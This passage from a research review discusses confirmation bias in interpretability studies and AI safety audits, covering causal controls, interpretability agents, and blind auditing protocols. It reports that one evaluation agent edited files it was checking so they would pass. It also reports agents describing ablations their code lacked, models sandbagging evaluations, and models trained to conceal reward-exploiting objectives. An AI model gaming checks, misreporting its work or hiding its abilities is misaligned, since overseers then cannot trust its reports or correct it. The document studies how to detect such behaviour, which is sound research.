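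Suppose the explanation is that certain heads send only the order of the two names. The researcher replaces their activity on the sentence about Mary and John with their activity on a random sentence that has different names in the same order. The researcher also replaces the activity of components outside the circuit, using activity from any sentence. If the explanation is right, the model should do about as well as before. If its performance drops, the heads were sending something the explanation left out.

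This is a severe test of an explanation that leaves a lot out, but a very detailed explanation can pass too easily. If the researcher says that every difference between inputs matters, nothing can be swapped and the score is perfect. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues similarly criticize causal interventions in general for not measuring how much an explanation simplifies the network. Researchers should therefore report how much activity the explanation allowed them to swap, along with the score.

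Claudia Shi and colleagues developed formal statistical tests for circuits in 2024, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They test whether the circuit alone preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour disappears without the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything superfluous. Lan and colleagues write the last condition, minimality, roughly as follows, where D measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's:

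D(circuit without component k) > D(circuit), for every k in the circuit

Shi and colleagues applied their tests to six known circuits. Circuits built into a model by hand met the ideal criteria, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees.

Backup components make minimality hard to interpret. If either of two heads is enough, removing one changes nothing, so a circuit that contains both fails the test even though both take part. Shi and colleagues also have tests that compare a circuit with random ones, but these are too easy to pass. A random set of heads as large as the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John would include all three name mover heads only about 0.5% of the time, so almost any sensible guess would outperform the random sets. A rival circuit proposed by another researcher is a better comparison.

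### Whether control of the model is enough

Someone who wants to stop a model from giving dangerous advice may not care how it produces that advice, and could object that arguments about dormant pathways are irrelevant if steering works. Méloux and colleagues are sympathetic to part of this objection. They treat explanations as tools for prediction and control, and doubt that a network has one correct explanation. Makelov and colleagues likewise accept using a dormant pathway to edit a fact in a model, because the aim is to change the model, not to describe it.

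ROME edits a fact in a model by slightly adjusting one MLP's weights, and other researchers had noticed that it works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues found that in many layers the edit is almost equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that the intervention stopped working when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues also cite two 2023 studies in which editing one fact often failed to update others that depend on it, which matters even to someone who only wants to control the model's behavior.

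An intervention that controls a model's behaviour on the tested prompts may not work on new ones. Lee and colleagues list three common problems with interventions on features: they affect several behaviours at once, they work on some inputs but not on similar ones, and different features can appear to control the same behaviour. These are practical failures, whatever one thinks about true explanations. Lee and colleagues also give an example where control and explanation coincide. Some medical imaging models make every prediction through a layer of concepts that experts chose beforehand, and correcting those concepts improved predictions about arthritis in knee X-rays. The designers knew what the layer represented because they had trained it to represent those concepts.

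An auditor often needs to know more than whether a direction can control a model's behavior. A direction that makes a model deceptive when added may be inactive when the model deceives without intervention, and a monitor that tracks the direction would then miss the deception. To test the claim "adding this direction reduces dangerous answers by half on these kinds of prompt", an auditor needs to compare against random directions, try new prompts and check for side effects. To test the claim "this direction is how the model decides", the auditor also has to show that the model uses the direction without intervention.

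### An order for the controls

Starting with the controls that take the least effort makes sense, because a claim that fails one may not need the rest. Someone who claims only to control the model does not need controls 6 and 10.

| Order | Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report the effect in logits and as a share of changed answers | An effect that depends on the measure or is too small to alter behaviour |
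| 2 | Repeat the intervention on inputs where the claim predicts no effect | General damage, or a broader function than the claim describes |
| 3 | Intervene on random components, or on random directions of the same length | An effect that any disturbance of that size would have |
| 4 | Use a different replacement value, such as an average or activity from another input | Disruption from unnatural activity |
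| 5 | Patch in both directions, and ablate likely backups together | Components that look unimportant because others can replace them, or insufficient because they need a partner |
| 6 | Patch the whole component, and remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output | A direction that works only by switching on an idle pathway |
| 7 | Run the entire search again on randomised networks | A method that finds structure everywhere |
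| 8 | Swap activity that the explanation treats as equivalent | Information that the explanation leaves out |
| 9 | Repeat the interventions on a trained network that cannot use the mechanism | Tests that a wrong explanation would also pass |
| 10 | Look for a different circuit that scores as well | Mistaking one of several possible explanations for the only one |

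## Tools and AI agents that prompt a search for counterevidence

Ten controls are hard to remember, and a researcher who already believes a claim can easily skip the one that would have refuted it. Software could run some of these controls automatically. The Whyline, a debugging tool, similarly showed people evidence against assumptions they had not thought to question. Data scientists with interactive explanation tools were no more accurate than those with static charts, so making a tool interactive is not enough. Which evidence a tool shows, and when, probably matters more.

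### What the user sees first

A researcher who looks up a feature on Neuronpedia will usually find a short description and the text that activates the feature most, although *Follow the Features* found that some entries lack one or both. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, note that automated methods also write such descriptions from the most activating examples. The description and the text are therefore likely to agree even if the description is wrong. The researcher has a hypothesis and some apparent support for it before running any test.

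AI tools that help people make decisions have a similar problem. Most recommend one answer, and some explain it. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that these explanations work as persuasion, because they justify the recommendation and typically leave out the evidence against it. Trials of several remedies give some idea of what might work in interpretability.

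### Holding back the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts quick, intuitive judgement so that people think more carefully. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and having to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

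*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested cognitive forcing in tools that recommend decisions, for example by showing the AI's recommendation only on request or after a wait. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with simply showing an explanation. But decisions were no better overall, as *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) points out. This could happen if people who become warier of wrong recommendations also reject some correct ones.

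*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. These designs also most helped people who score high on "need for cognition" (enjoyment of demanding thought). Interpretability researchers may well be such people, but they can also switch off or replace a tool that annoys them.

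### Evidence for and against every option

Miller objects that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation, and that the tool still explains one answer and gives little help with the others. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user chooses a hypothesis and the tool shows evidence for and against it, however likely the tool rates it.

His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. An interpretability tool could do the same for the descriptions "court rulings" and "all legal text", listing passages that fit each one and passages that conflict with it.

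In support, Miller cites Jenny Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. This is encouraging for interpretability researchers, because they can hardly avoid having a favourite hypothesis.

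Two groups have tested evaluative AI, with different results. *From Evidence to Decision* (Le et al., 2024) compared it with ordinary recommendations and with explanations alone in two experiments where participants classified house prices as low, medium or high. Evaluative AI improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary recommendations, although participants ignored good advice slightly more often. They also relied more on the evidence and less on their own background knowledge.

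Kornowicz gave people recruited online 20 facts about each of four individuals and asked them to estimate how likely it was that each earned more than the median income. Participants earned up to £6 extra for accurate estimates. Some worked without help, and others saw a recommendation, evidence for and against, or both. A fifth group had evaluative AI, with one button to reveal the evidence for a high income and another to reveal the evidence against. Evaluative AI did not significantly improve this group's estimates, and they engaged only superficially with the evidence.

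The tasks differed in several ways, so it is hard to say why only one study found a benefit. One possible reason is that Le and colleagues displayed some of the evidence by default, whereas Kornowicz's evaluative group had to ask for it. Miller had already acknowledged that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. He also noted that studies finding such disengagement mostly tested members of the public on low-stakes decisions, so experts may behave differently.

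The evidence in Kornowicz's tool also came from SHAP, so both lists would have reflected any false pattern the AI model had learned. An interpretability tool can do better by showing measured activations, which do not depend on whether the description is right.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

Research on scalable oversight studies how people can check AI systems more capable than themselves. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simple aids help when people know that a model is right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

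In the first study, 192 people answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a probability for each answer, discussed the question with a language model, and then revised the probability. The model's answer was right for three of the four questions. Before the discussion, half the participants read arguments that a model had written for both answers.

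The arguments made people defer less to the model. Participants who read them raised their odds on the model's answer about threefold on average, compared with about fivefold for the others. They were right after the discussion 73% of the time, compared with 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much accuracy improved. In an exploratory comparison, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate when the model was wrong. A benefit limited to those questions would be easy to miss in the overall figures. If the arguments raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on the quarter of questions the model got wrong and did nothing on the rest, average accuracy would rise by only three points.

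The second study gave people more time and better sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, giving a probability before and after seeing GPT-4's answer. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online and gave a final probability. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

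In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching the question, even when the answer was wrong. This included people who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any part of GPT-4's argument made people trust its conclusion. This is a plausible case of confirmation bias, but on hard questions a search may also mislead someone with no prior view. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer also averaged 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study, but the group was too small to show whether withholding the answer helped.

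### What an interpretability tool could do

These results can help in judging five changes to a page like Neuronpedia's.

| Design | How it acts on the user | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record a prediction before showing the result | The user cannot adjust the claim afterwards without noticing | Unclear: everyone in both oversight studies did this, so the studies cannot show its effect |
| Ask for a rival description | The user has something to test the favourite against | Mixed: arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong, but supplying an alternative did not change which tests Carruth's participants chose |
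| Run near misses and a random control by default | Counterevidence appears even if the user never thinks of looking for it | Indirect: Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests relying on top examples often miss descriptions that are too broad |
| Show the worst-fitting examples beside the best | Errors are as visible as successes | Mixed and indirect: the two studies of evaluative AI disagree, and neither used features |
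| Hide which examples come from the feature and which from a control | The user cannot read the expected pattern into the feature's examples alone | Indirect: Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators, who did not know which sets were which, found patterns even in random directions |

The indirect evidence shows that the hidden information is worth having, but it does not show that researchers would use it well. Running controls by default still looks like the safest option, because users do not have to ask for them. To make sure users notice the results, the tool could show the failure rate on near misses next to the description, in the same size type.

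The default controls have to suit the description, because almost any description of legal text would look good when compared against random web pages. Recording a prediction takes only a few seconds and lets other people see whether the claim changed, even if it does nothing for the user's judgement. The second oversight study suggests that a record alone will not keep people from becoming overconfident.

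Writing the near misses by hand for thousands of features would take far too long, but a language model can do it, and recent systems let the model plan the experiments as well.

### An agent that revises its hypotheses

Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain each component of an already known circuit. It starts with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten sentences. In every round, it lists three to five hypotheses and chooses experiments, such as activation patching, to test them. They instructed it to run experiments that "refine or falsify" the hypotheses and to run tests on new sentences. It stops when it decides it has an answer. On average, it used 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

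Some of its experiments were good. It tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" on a head that is active in sentences like the one about Mary and John, to test whether the head is still active without a verb of giving. It also replaced the people with a company and a client.

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a simpler system in which the same model read a fixed set of results and wrote its description in one pass. GPT-5 then judged how well both sets of descriptions matched those published for six circuits. The agent did no better overall. The score gives no credit for testing a conclusion well, so this result does not show that the agent's extra experiments were worthless. The score also treats the published descriptions as correct, so an agent that rightly doubted that head 2.6 is a previous-token head would score lower.

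Another problem is that the systems may answer from memory rather than from the experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John, it listed the heads by number and described their roles without running an experiment. It had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. To test how much the systems relied on the experiments, the researchers mixed the real results with scrambled ones. Accuracy dropped sharply once the scrambled part exceeded 70% of the mixture, so the systems were using the results. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, either because the real pattern was still visible or because the systems supplied what was missing from memory.

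Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The test can show that an agent has grouped heads wrongly, but an agent that remembers the correct groups would still pass.

### Which agents look for counterexamples

Three other systems take different approaches. InterpAgent, by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, finds and describes features. Mechanist, by Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), proposes mechanisms and tests them. MechEvalAgent, from *The Story is Not the Science*, checks research by other agents or people.

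| System | How it looks for counterexamples | What its developers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Haklay and colleagues' agent | Lists rivals in every round and tries new sentences | Final descriptions and groupings |
| InterpAgent | Tests each description on matched cases that should not activate the feature | Final descriptions |
| Mechanist | Repeats supported findings with other methods, data or models | Hypotheses, experimental design, execution and analysis |
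| MechEvalAgent | Reruns the code and tries the finding on new models or data | Its verdicts on other people's and agents' research, compared with human verdicts |

Of these tools, InterpAgent has the most explicit search for counterevidence. For each description, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores competing descriptions on seven measures, examines where the descriptions fail and revises them. It can stop early only if the best description has stabilised and new negative cases reveal no further counterexamples. If two different descriptions do about equally well, it reports both. In one case, it replaced a vague label about "knowledge and understanding" of technology with one about informal French phrasing, which the original label had missed.

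The overall results are less convincing than this example. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each feature's original description with up to four refined ones. A refined description ranked first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But with four refined descriptions, a random ranking would put one of them first 80% of the time. A better test of whether refinement helps would compare the original with only the final refined description, where chance would give 50%.

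Mechanist tests a finding further when the evidence supports it, which is the opposite of the human habit of rechecking only unwelcome results. It also uses random controls. In one study, it looked for attention heads that a small model uses to report what someone falsely believes. Disabling one head cut accuracy on this task from 86% to 34%, a much larger effect than disabling random heads had, and hardly changed the model's predictions of ordinary text. Mechanist's agents run on Claude, and GPT-5.4, a model from a different company, reviews their work.

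However, Mechanist can revise a hypothesis or experiment and try again until the conclusion holds up or its budget runs out, so its reports should include the number of attempts it made.

Wang, Fang and colleagues gave Mechanist claims from 16 recent papers, without the papers themselves, and had three human experts rate how it tested the claims. Mechanist scored 83% for experimental design, which included using suitable controls, and did better than Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. Since all 16 claims came from published papers, the benchmark barely tests whether Mechanist would reject a plausible but false claim.

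MechEvalAgent examines a project's plan, code and report, then reruns the experiments. Its developers tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. It found 67 of the 87 problems that human judges identified, and 51 that the judges did not identify. Some of the extra problems are minor or disputable. For instance, it penalised repeated blocks of code that the judges accepted, and it marked a project as failing a check if the project failed that check in any of three runs. The three judges were also among its developers. But running the code clearly helped, because the tool's agreement with the judges fell from over 80% to about 45% when it could not run the code.

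### Whether agents remove human bias

An AI agent can avoid some human failings. It does not get bored after twenty near misses, and it has no career that depends on a neat result. Its developers can also make it run every control before it reaches a conclusion.

But an AI agent can pick up human habits in other ways. Language models favoured positive tests in the number puzzle, and people write the agents' instructions. Haklay and colleagues' patching instructions tell their agent that if a patch makes the correct word less probable, the component is "NECESSARY for optimal performance", but the patch may only have disrupted later layers. An agent that follows this instruction will make the same mistake on every component, and running it more often will only produce more agreement. The instructions are better for cases where a patch has no effect, because they give two possible explanations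 and suggest further tests to distinguish them.

Agents can also hide bias behind a confident report. In one project that MechEvalAgent checked, an agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, an agent called a circuit important although ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan's talk about the same project, describes agents that reported ablations their code did not contain. One agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on a list, which a reader could not have discovered from the report alone.

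In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, or played down negative evidence. Stricter instructions nearly stopped this, but Tan acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. Polished reports from agents could increase that risk.

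Someone who reads an agent's conclusion and then checks it is much like the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answer before doing their research. It would be safer to look at the raw results, with the control runs unlabelled, and write down an interpretation before reading the agent's report. Developers could also give agents plausible but false hypotheses about components with known functions, as in the proposed study of human researchers, and count how often each agent rejects them. Unlike a comparison with published answers, this test would reward an agent for discovering that a hypothesis it was given is false.

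## Planning and judging a safety audit

Confirmation bias can skew a safety audit toward either verdict. An auditor who suspects a fault tends to collect signs of it, and even a sound model produces some odd outputs that can look like evidence. An auditor who expects a clean result may run a few tests, find nothing and treat this as proof of safety, although those tests might also have missed a real fault.

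In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five language models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they scored below their real ability on some tests. The other three were sound, but the team could give any model distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team, not told which models were sandbagging, had 160 person-hours to find them. It flagged all three sound models and missed one of the sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues blame these errors on too much reliance on transcripts and prompting, because the distracting habits made sound models look suspicious. Nobody measured the auditors' biases, but the result shows that someone looking for a fault can find a lot of apparent evidence in a sound model.

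An auditor can guard against both errors by working in this order:

1. List rival accounts of the model.
2. Write down what each account predicts, and when testing will stop.
3. Explore with part of the budget, and use the rest to test the resulting claim on fresh cases.
4. Have a second team try to refute the finding.
5. Run the same methods on models with and without a planted fault, under blind labels.
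6. Report every test, including those that failed.

Nobody appears to have tested this protocol as a whole. The evidence for the separate steps comes from several fields and varies in strength.

### Listing rival accounts

Suppose a model scores poorly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and the auditor suspects sandbagging. The model might instead lack the knowledge, or it might have the knowledge but misinterpret the required answer format. A table of what each explanation predicts for each test shows which tests would distinguish the three.

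| Test | Sandbagging | Lacks the knowledge | Misreads the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model on one correct answer | Score jumps | Little change | Score jumps |
| Ask the same questions in another format | Score stays low | Score stays low | Score rises |
| Ask harmless biology questions in the original format | Score is normal | Score may be low | Score is low |

The training test detected sandbagging more effectively than any other method Taylor and colleagues' auditors tried. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging. A jump in score is therefore evidence that the model did not lack the knowledge, but the auditor needs one of the other tests to rule out a harmless explanation.

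Intelligence analysts have long used a similar table. In the "analysis of competing hypotheses", which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, an analyst marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Trials of the method have had mixed results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias only in people with no professional experience of analysis. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those trained in it skipped some of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced their confirmation bias was mixed. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported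 that analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no set method, while combining several analysts' judgements improved accuracy substantially.

One likely weakness is that the method counts contradictions without weighing them. An auditor can keep the list of rival explanations, which takes little time, but should estimate how probable each result is under each explanation, as with the likelihood ratios for the court-rulings feature. Several people can make these estimates separately and then average them.

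### Fixing predictions and stopping rules

Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down which outcomes would count for and against each hypothesis, which runs to exclude, and how much testing to do. Taylor and colleagues set such rules for their game. The auditors won only if they gave every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every sound model no more than 50%, and a referee found their evidence clear enough. They also had a fixed number of hours. This kind of limit prevents an auditor from stopping at the first welcome result or continuing until one turns up.

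Researchers in other fields do something similar when they preregister a study, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became normal, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, for which a journal accepts the plan before the researchers have results. But van den Akker and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistration in Practice*, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others and found no difference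 in the share of positive results.

These comparisons are observational. Medicine changed in other ways after 2000, and researchers may choose Registered Reports for their riskier ideas. Still, the contrast between the two psychology studies suggests that a plan reduces bias more when an outsider holds it and has promised to publish the results, whatever they are. An auditor could get a similar benefit by depositing the plan with a third party and having the developer agree in advance to publication.

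Exclusion rules also need to be set before the audit, because an auditor who chooses them afterwards can drop runs with unwelcome results. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states its rules for automated audits that give a model a task and an unnecessary opportunity to weaken some control over itself. The developers run 20 audits in each of 16 scenarios and drop those in which a judge model finds that the audited model recognised the test, that the setup was invalid, that the model never reached the decision, or that there is no evidence of what happened. They warn readers to interpret low rates with care.

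The number of remaining audits affects what a low rate can show. If none of 320 independent audits revealed the behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 0.9%. But these audits cover only 16 scenarios, and the 20 audits of each scenario share its peculiarities. If those 20 always came out the same way, there would be only 16 independent cases, and the behaviour could still occur in up to 17% of such scenarios.

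### Exploring, then testing on fresh cases

While exploring, an auditor can follow any lead and try any tool. Once the auditor has a claim, they should write it down and test it on prompts, conversations or models that were not used to form it. After their game, Taylor and colleagues tried several more methods, already knowing which models were sandbagging, and some looked promising. They point out that this is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won, because auditors with limited time can try only a few methods and settings and do not know which of them gives the right answer.

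No study shows how best to divide the budget between exploring and testing the final claim. A practical approach is to work out how many fresh cases the claim needs, set aside enough money and time for those, and explore with what is left. Without that reserve, exploration will tend to use up the whole budget.

Fresh tests can be cheap when the auditor can edit the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests explanations for it by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts. A complete investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs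 about $1 to $2. The system also records the edits that seemed promising but changed little.

A tool can narrow exploration too early. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator summaries of conversations that another auditing program had held with the model. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that other investigators almost never raised. Investigators with the summaries also missed some behaviours that investigators usually found without help. To avoid this, several auditors could explore separately with different tools and compare notes only after each has written down a hypothesis.

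### What internal tools add

An auditor should also ask whether examining the model's internals is worth part of the budget. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to deny having it. Their investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and sometimes had one extra tool. It made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

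With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three tools that automatically generated many varied prompts raised this to 52–58%. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but lowered average success by almost four percentage points on the models trained most effectively not to confess. One of these tools, which steered models towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator pursued these false leads.

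Internal tools did help in some investigations. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. However, the investigator discovered it in 15 of 16 runs with an automated prompting tool, so comparing the autoencoder only with chat would have made it look more necessary than it was.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this problem. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some models explained their decisions truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some described a different rule. Every investigator saw the same ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, tools that measure how sensitive a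 decision is to each part of the input improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

The models in both studies had planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues tested three activation-reading tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They asked an AI predictor whether a given edit to the prompt would change what the model did. The predictor did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The result held with stronger predictors from three companies, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so a weak predictor is unlikely to explain it.

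The study suggests that planted behaviour is easier to find because it often appears in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned. The cause of natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so the auditor needs to find the link between that cause and the behaviour. One tool's outputs stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The study excluded steering and activation patching because an intervention could come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. Its negative result therefore applies only to reading activations.

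Some researchers recommend interpretability tools mainly as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases of this use and found that Claude Opus could guess each hypothesis from a description of the behaviour. An auditor can run the same check with little effort by first asking someone without the tool to list hypotheses.

### Asking a second team to refute the finding

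Auditors have trouble seeing the weaknesses in their own findings. A second team should get the raw results, access to the model and its own budget, and should earn credit for showing that a finding is wrong. This team looks for a harmless explanation if the first team reports a fault, and for a missed fault if the first team reports a clean result. Both teams should agree in advance which results would decide whether the finding holds.

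Scientists call a similar arrangement adversarial collaboration. In *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (1988), Latham, Erez and Locke describe a dispute over whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. Latham and Erez had obtained conflicting results, so they designed new experiments together, with Locke as mediator. They traced most of the conflict to a difference in their instructions, since only one of them had given people a reason for the goal. Interpretability researchers could resolve some disputes this way, because different replacement values or measures of success can also produce conflicting results.

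Two teams can agree on tests and still disagree about what the results mean. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness wrote down conflicting predictions, which independent laboratories then tested on 256 people. *Adversarial Testing of Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness* (2025) reports results that challenged important claims of both theories, but the dispute continued. The people who have to act on an audit's conclusion therefore also need to see what the two teams still disagree about.

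### Mixing in known models under blind labels

Auditors can measure how often their methods are wrong only by testing them on models whose problems, if any, someone else already knows. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it. The fourth was the only team without access to the model's internals and training data.

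That result is encouraging, but every team studied the same faulty model, so the game could not be used to estimate how often auditors raise false alarms. The models in *AuditBench* also all had a planted behaviour, and the scoring did not penalise the investigator for nine wrong guesses out of ten. An auditor could report a fault in every model under such rules without being penalised. Taylor and colleagues' game exposed the problem because it included models without a fault.

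In a blind comparison, someone outside the audit team assigns code numbers to the model under audit, several models with planted faults and several sound ones. The team applies the same methods to all of them and commits to a verdict on each before learning which is which. The sound models should also have some extra training, such as training in a harmless habit. Otherwise the team may only learn to recognise that a model has been tampered with. Complete blinding will sometimes be impossible because the team may recognise a well-known model by its style.

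How someone plants a fault also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then trained new models on these models' outputs. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the new ones. When the original model had learned its quirk from pairs of better and worse answers, the oracle identified the quirk in the new model 5.6% of the time.

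Faults can be easier to find in a more natural model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of the models from the previous study. The logit lens showed quirks more clearly in the models that had kept more of their general abilities, with a correlation of 0.76 for scores on a test of general knowledge. Crude training can damage a model in ways that hide a fault or expose it. Auditors should therefore plant faults by several methods and report the results for each, since nobody knows which method best imitates an accidental fault.

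### What an alarm and a silence are worth

Suppose a method finds a planted fault in 70% of faulty models and raises a false alarm in 10% of sound ones. Before the audit, there is a 5% chance that the model has the fault. Of 1,000 such models, 50 would be faulty and 950 sound. The method would flag 35 of the faulty models and 95 of the sound ones, so after an alarm the probability of a fault is

35 / (35 + 95) = 27%

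The method would stay silent on 15 faulty models and 855 sound ones, so after a silence the probability is

15 / (15 + 855) = 1.7%

An auditor who suspected a fault might treat the alarm as near proof, although almost three in four alarms would be false. An auditor who expected a clean result might attribute the low 1.7% probability of a fault entirely to the method, although the probability was only 5% before the test.

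The 70% detection rate comes from planted faults. If real faults were harder to find by the same proportion as the quirks in Szablewski and colleagues' second set of models, the rate would drop to 28%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the drop for real faults.

| Faulty models detected | Sound models flagged | Probability of a fault after an alarm | After a silence |
|---|---|---|---|
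| 70% | 10% | 27% | 1.7% |
| 28% | 10% | 13% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 70% | 30% | 11% | 2.2% |

When faults are harder to detect, the result is less informative whether or not the method flags the model. At a detection rate of 28%, finding nothing lowers the probability of a fault only from 5% to 4.0%, which would hardly justify releasing a model that seemed too risky before. At a detection rate of 10%, the method flags faulty and sound models equally often, so its result gives no information. The last row shows the results if sound models often have odd habits that the method flags.

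Detection and false-alarm rates are uncertain when the auditor has tested few models. If a method finds 7 of 10 planted faults, its true detection rate could be as low as 39%. If it flags 1 of 10 sound models, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%. An alarm would then raise the probability of a fault from 5% to only about 9%. Testing five models, as in the sandbagging game, can reveal a serious weakness, but five is too few to estimate a rate.

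A second alarm from an independent method with the original rates would raise the probability from 27% to 72%. But two tools that read the same activations are not independent, because the same harmless quirk may trigger a false alarm in both. Before counting agreement as extra evidence, auditors should check how often their tools make the same mistakes on the blind models.

Readers may also disagree about the 5%. Someone who started at 20% would end up at 64% after an alarm and 7.7% if there was no alarm. An audit report should therefore include the detection and false-alarm rates, so that readers can use their own starting figure.

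### Reporting failures, and what system cards report

A complete report lists every planned test with its prediction and result, identifies which tests the auditors added later, and includes the tools that found nothing. Without the failures, readers cannot tell whether a single success came from one attempt or twenty.

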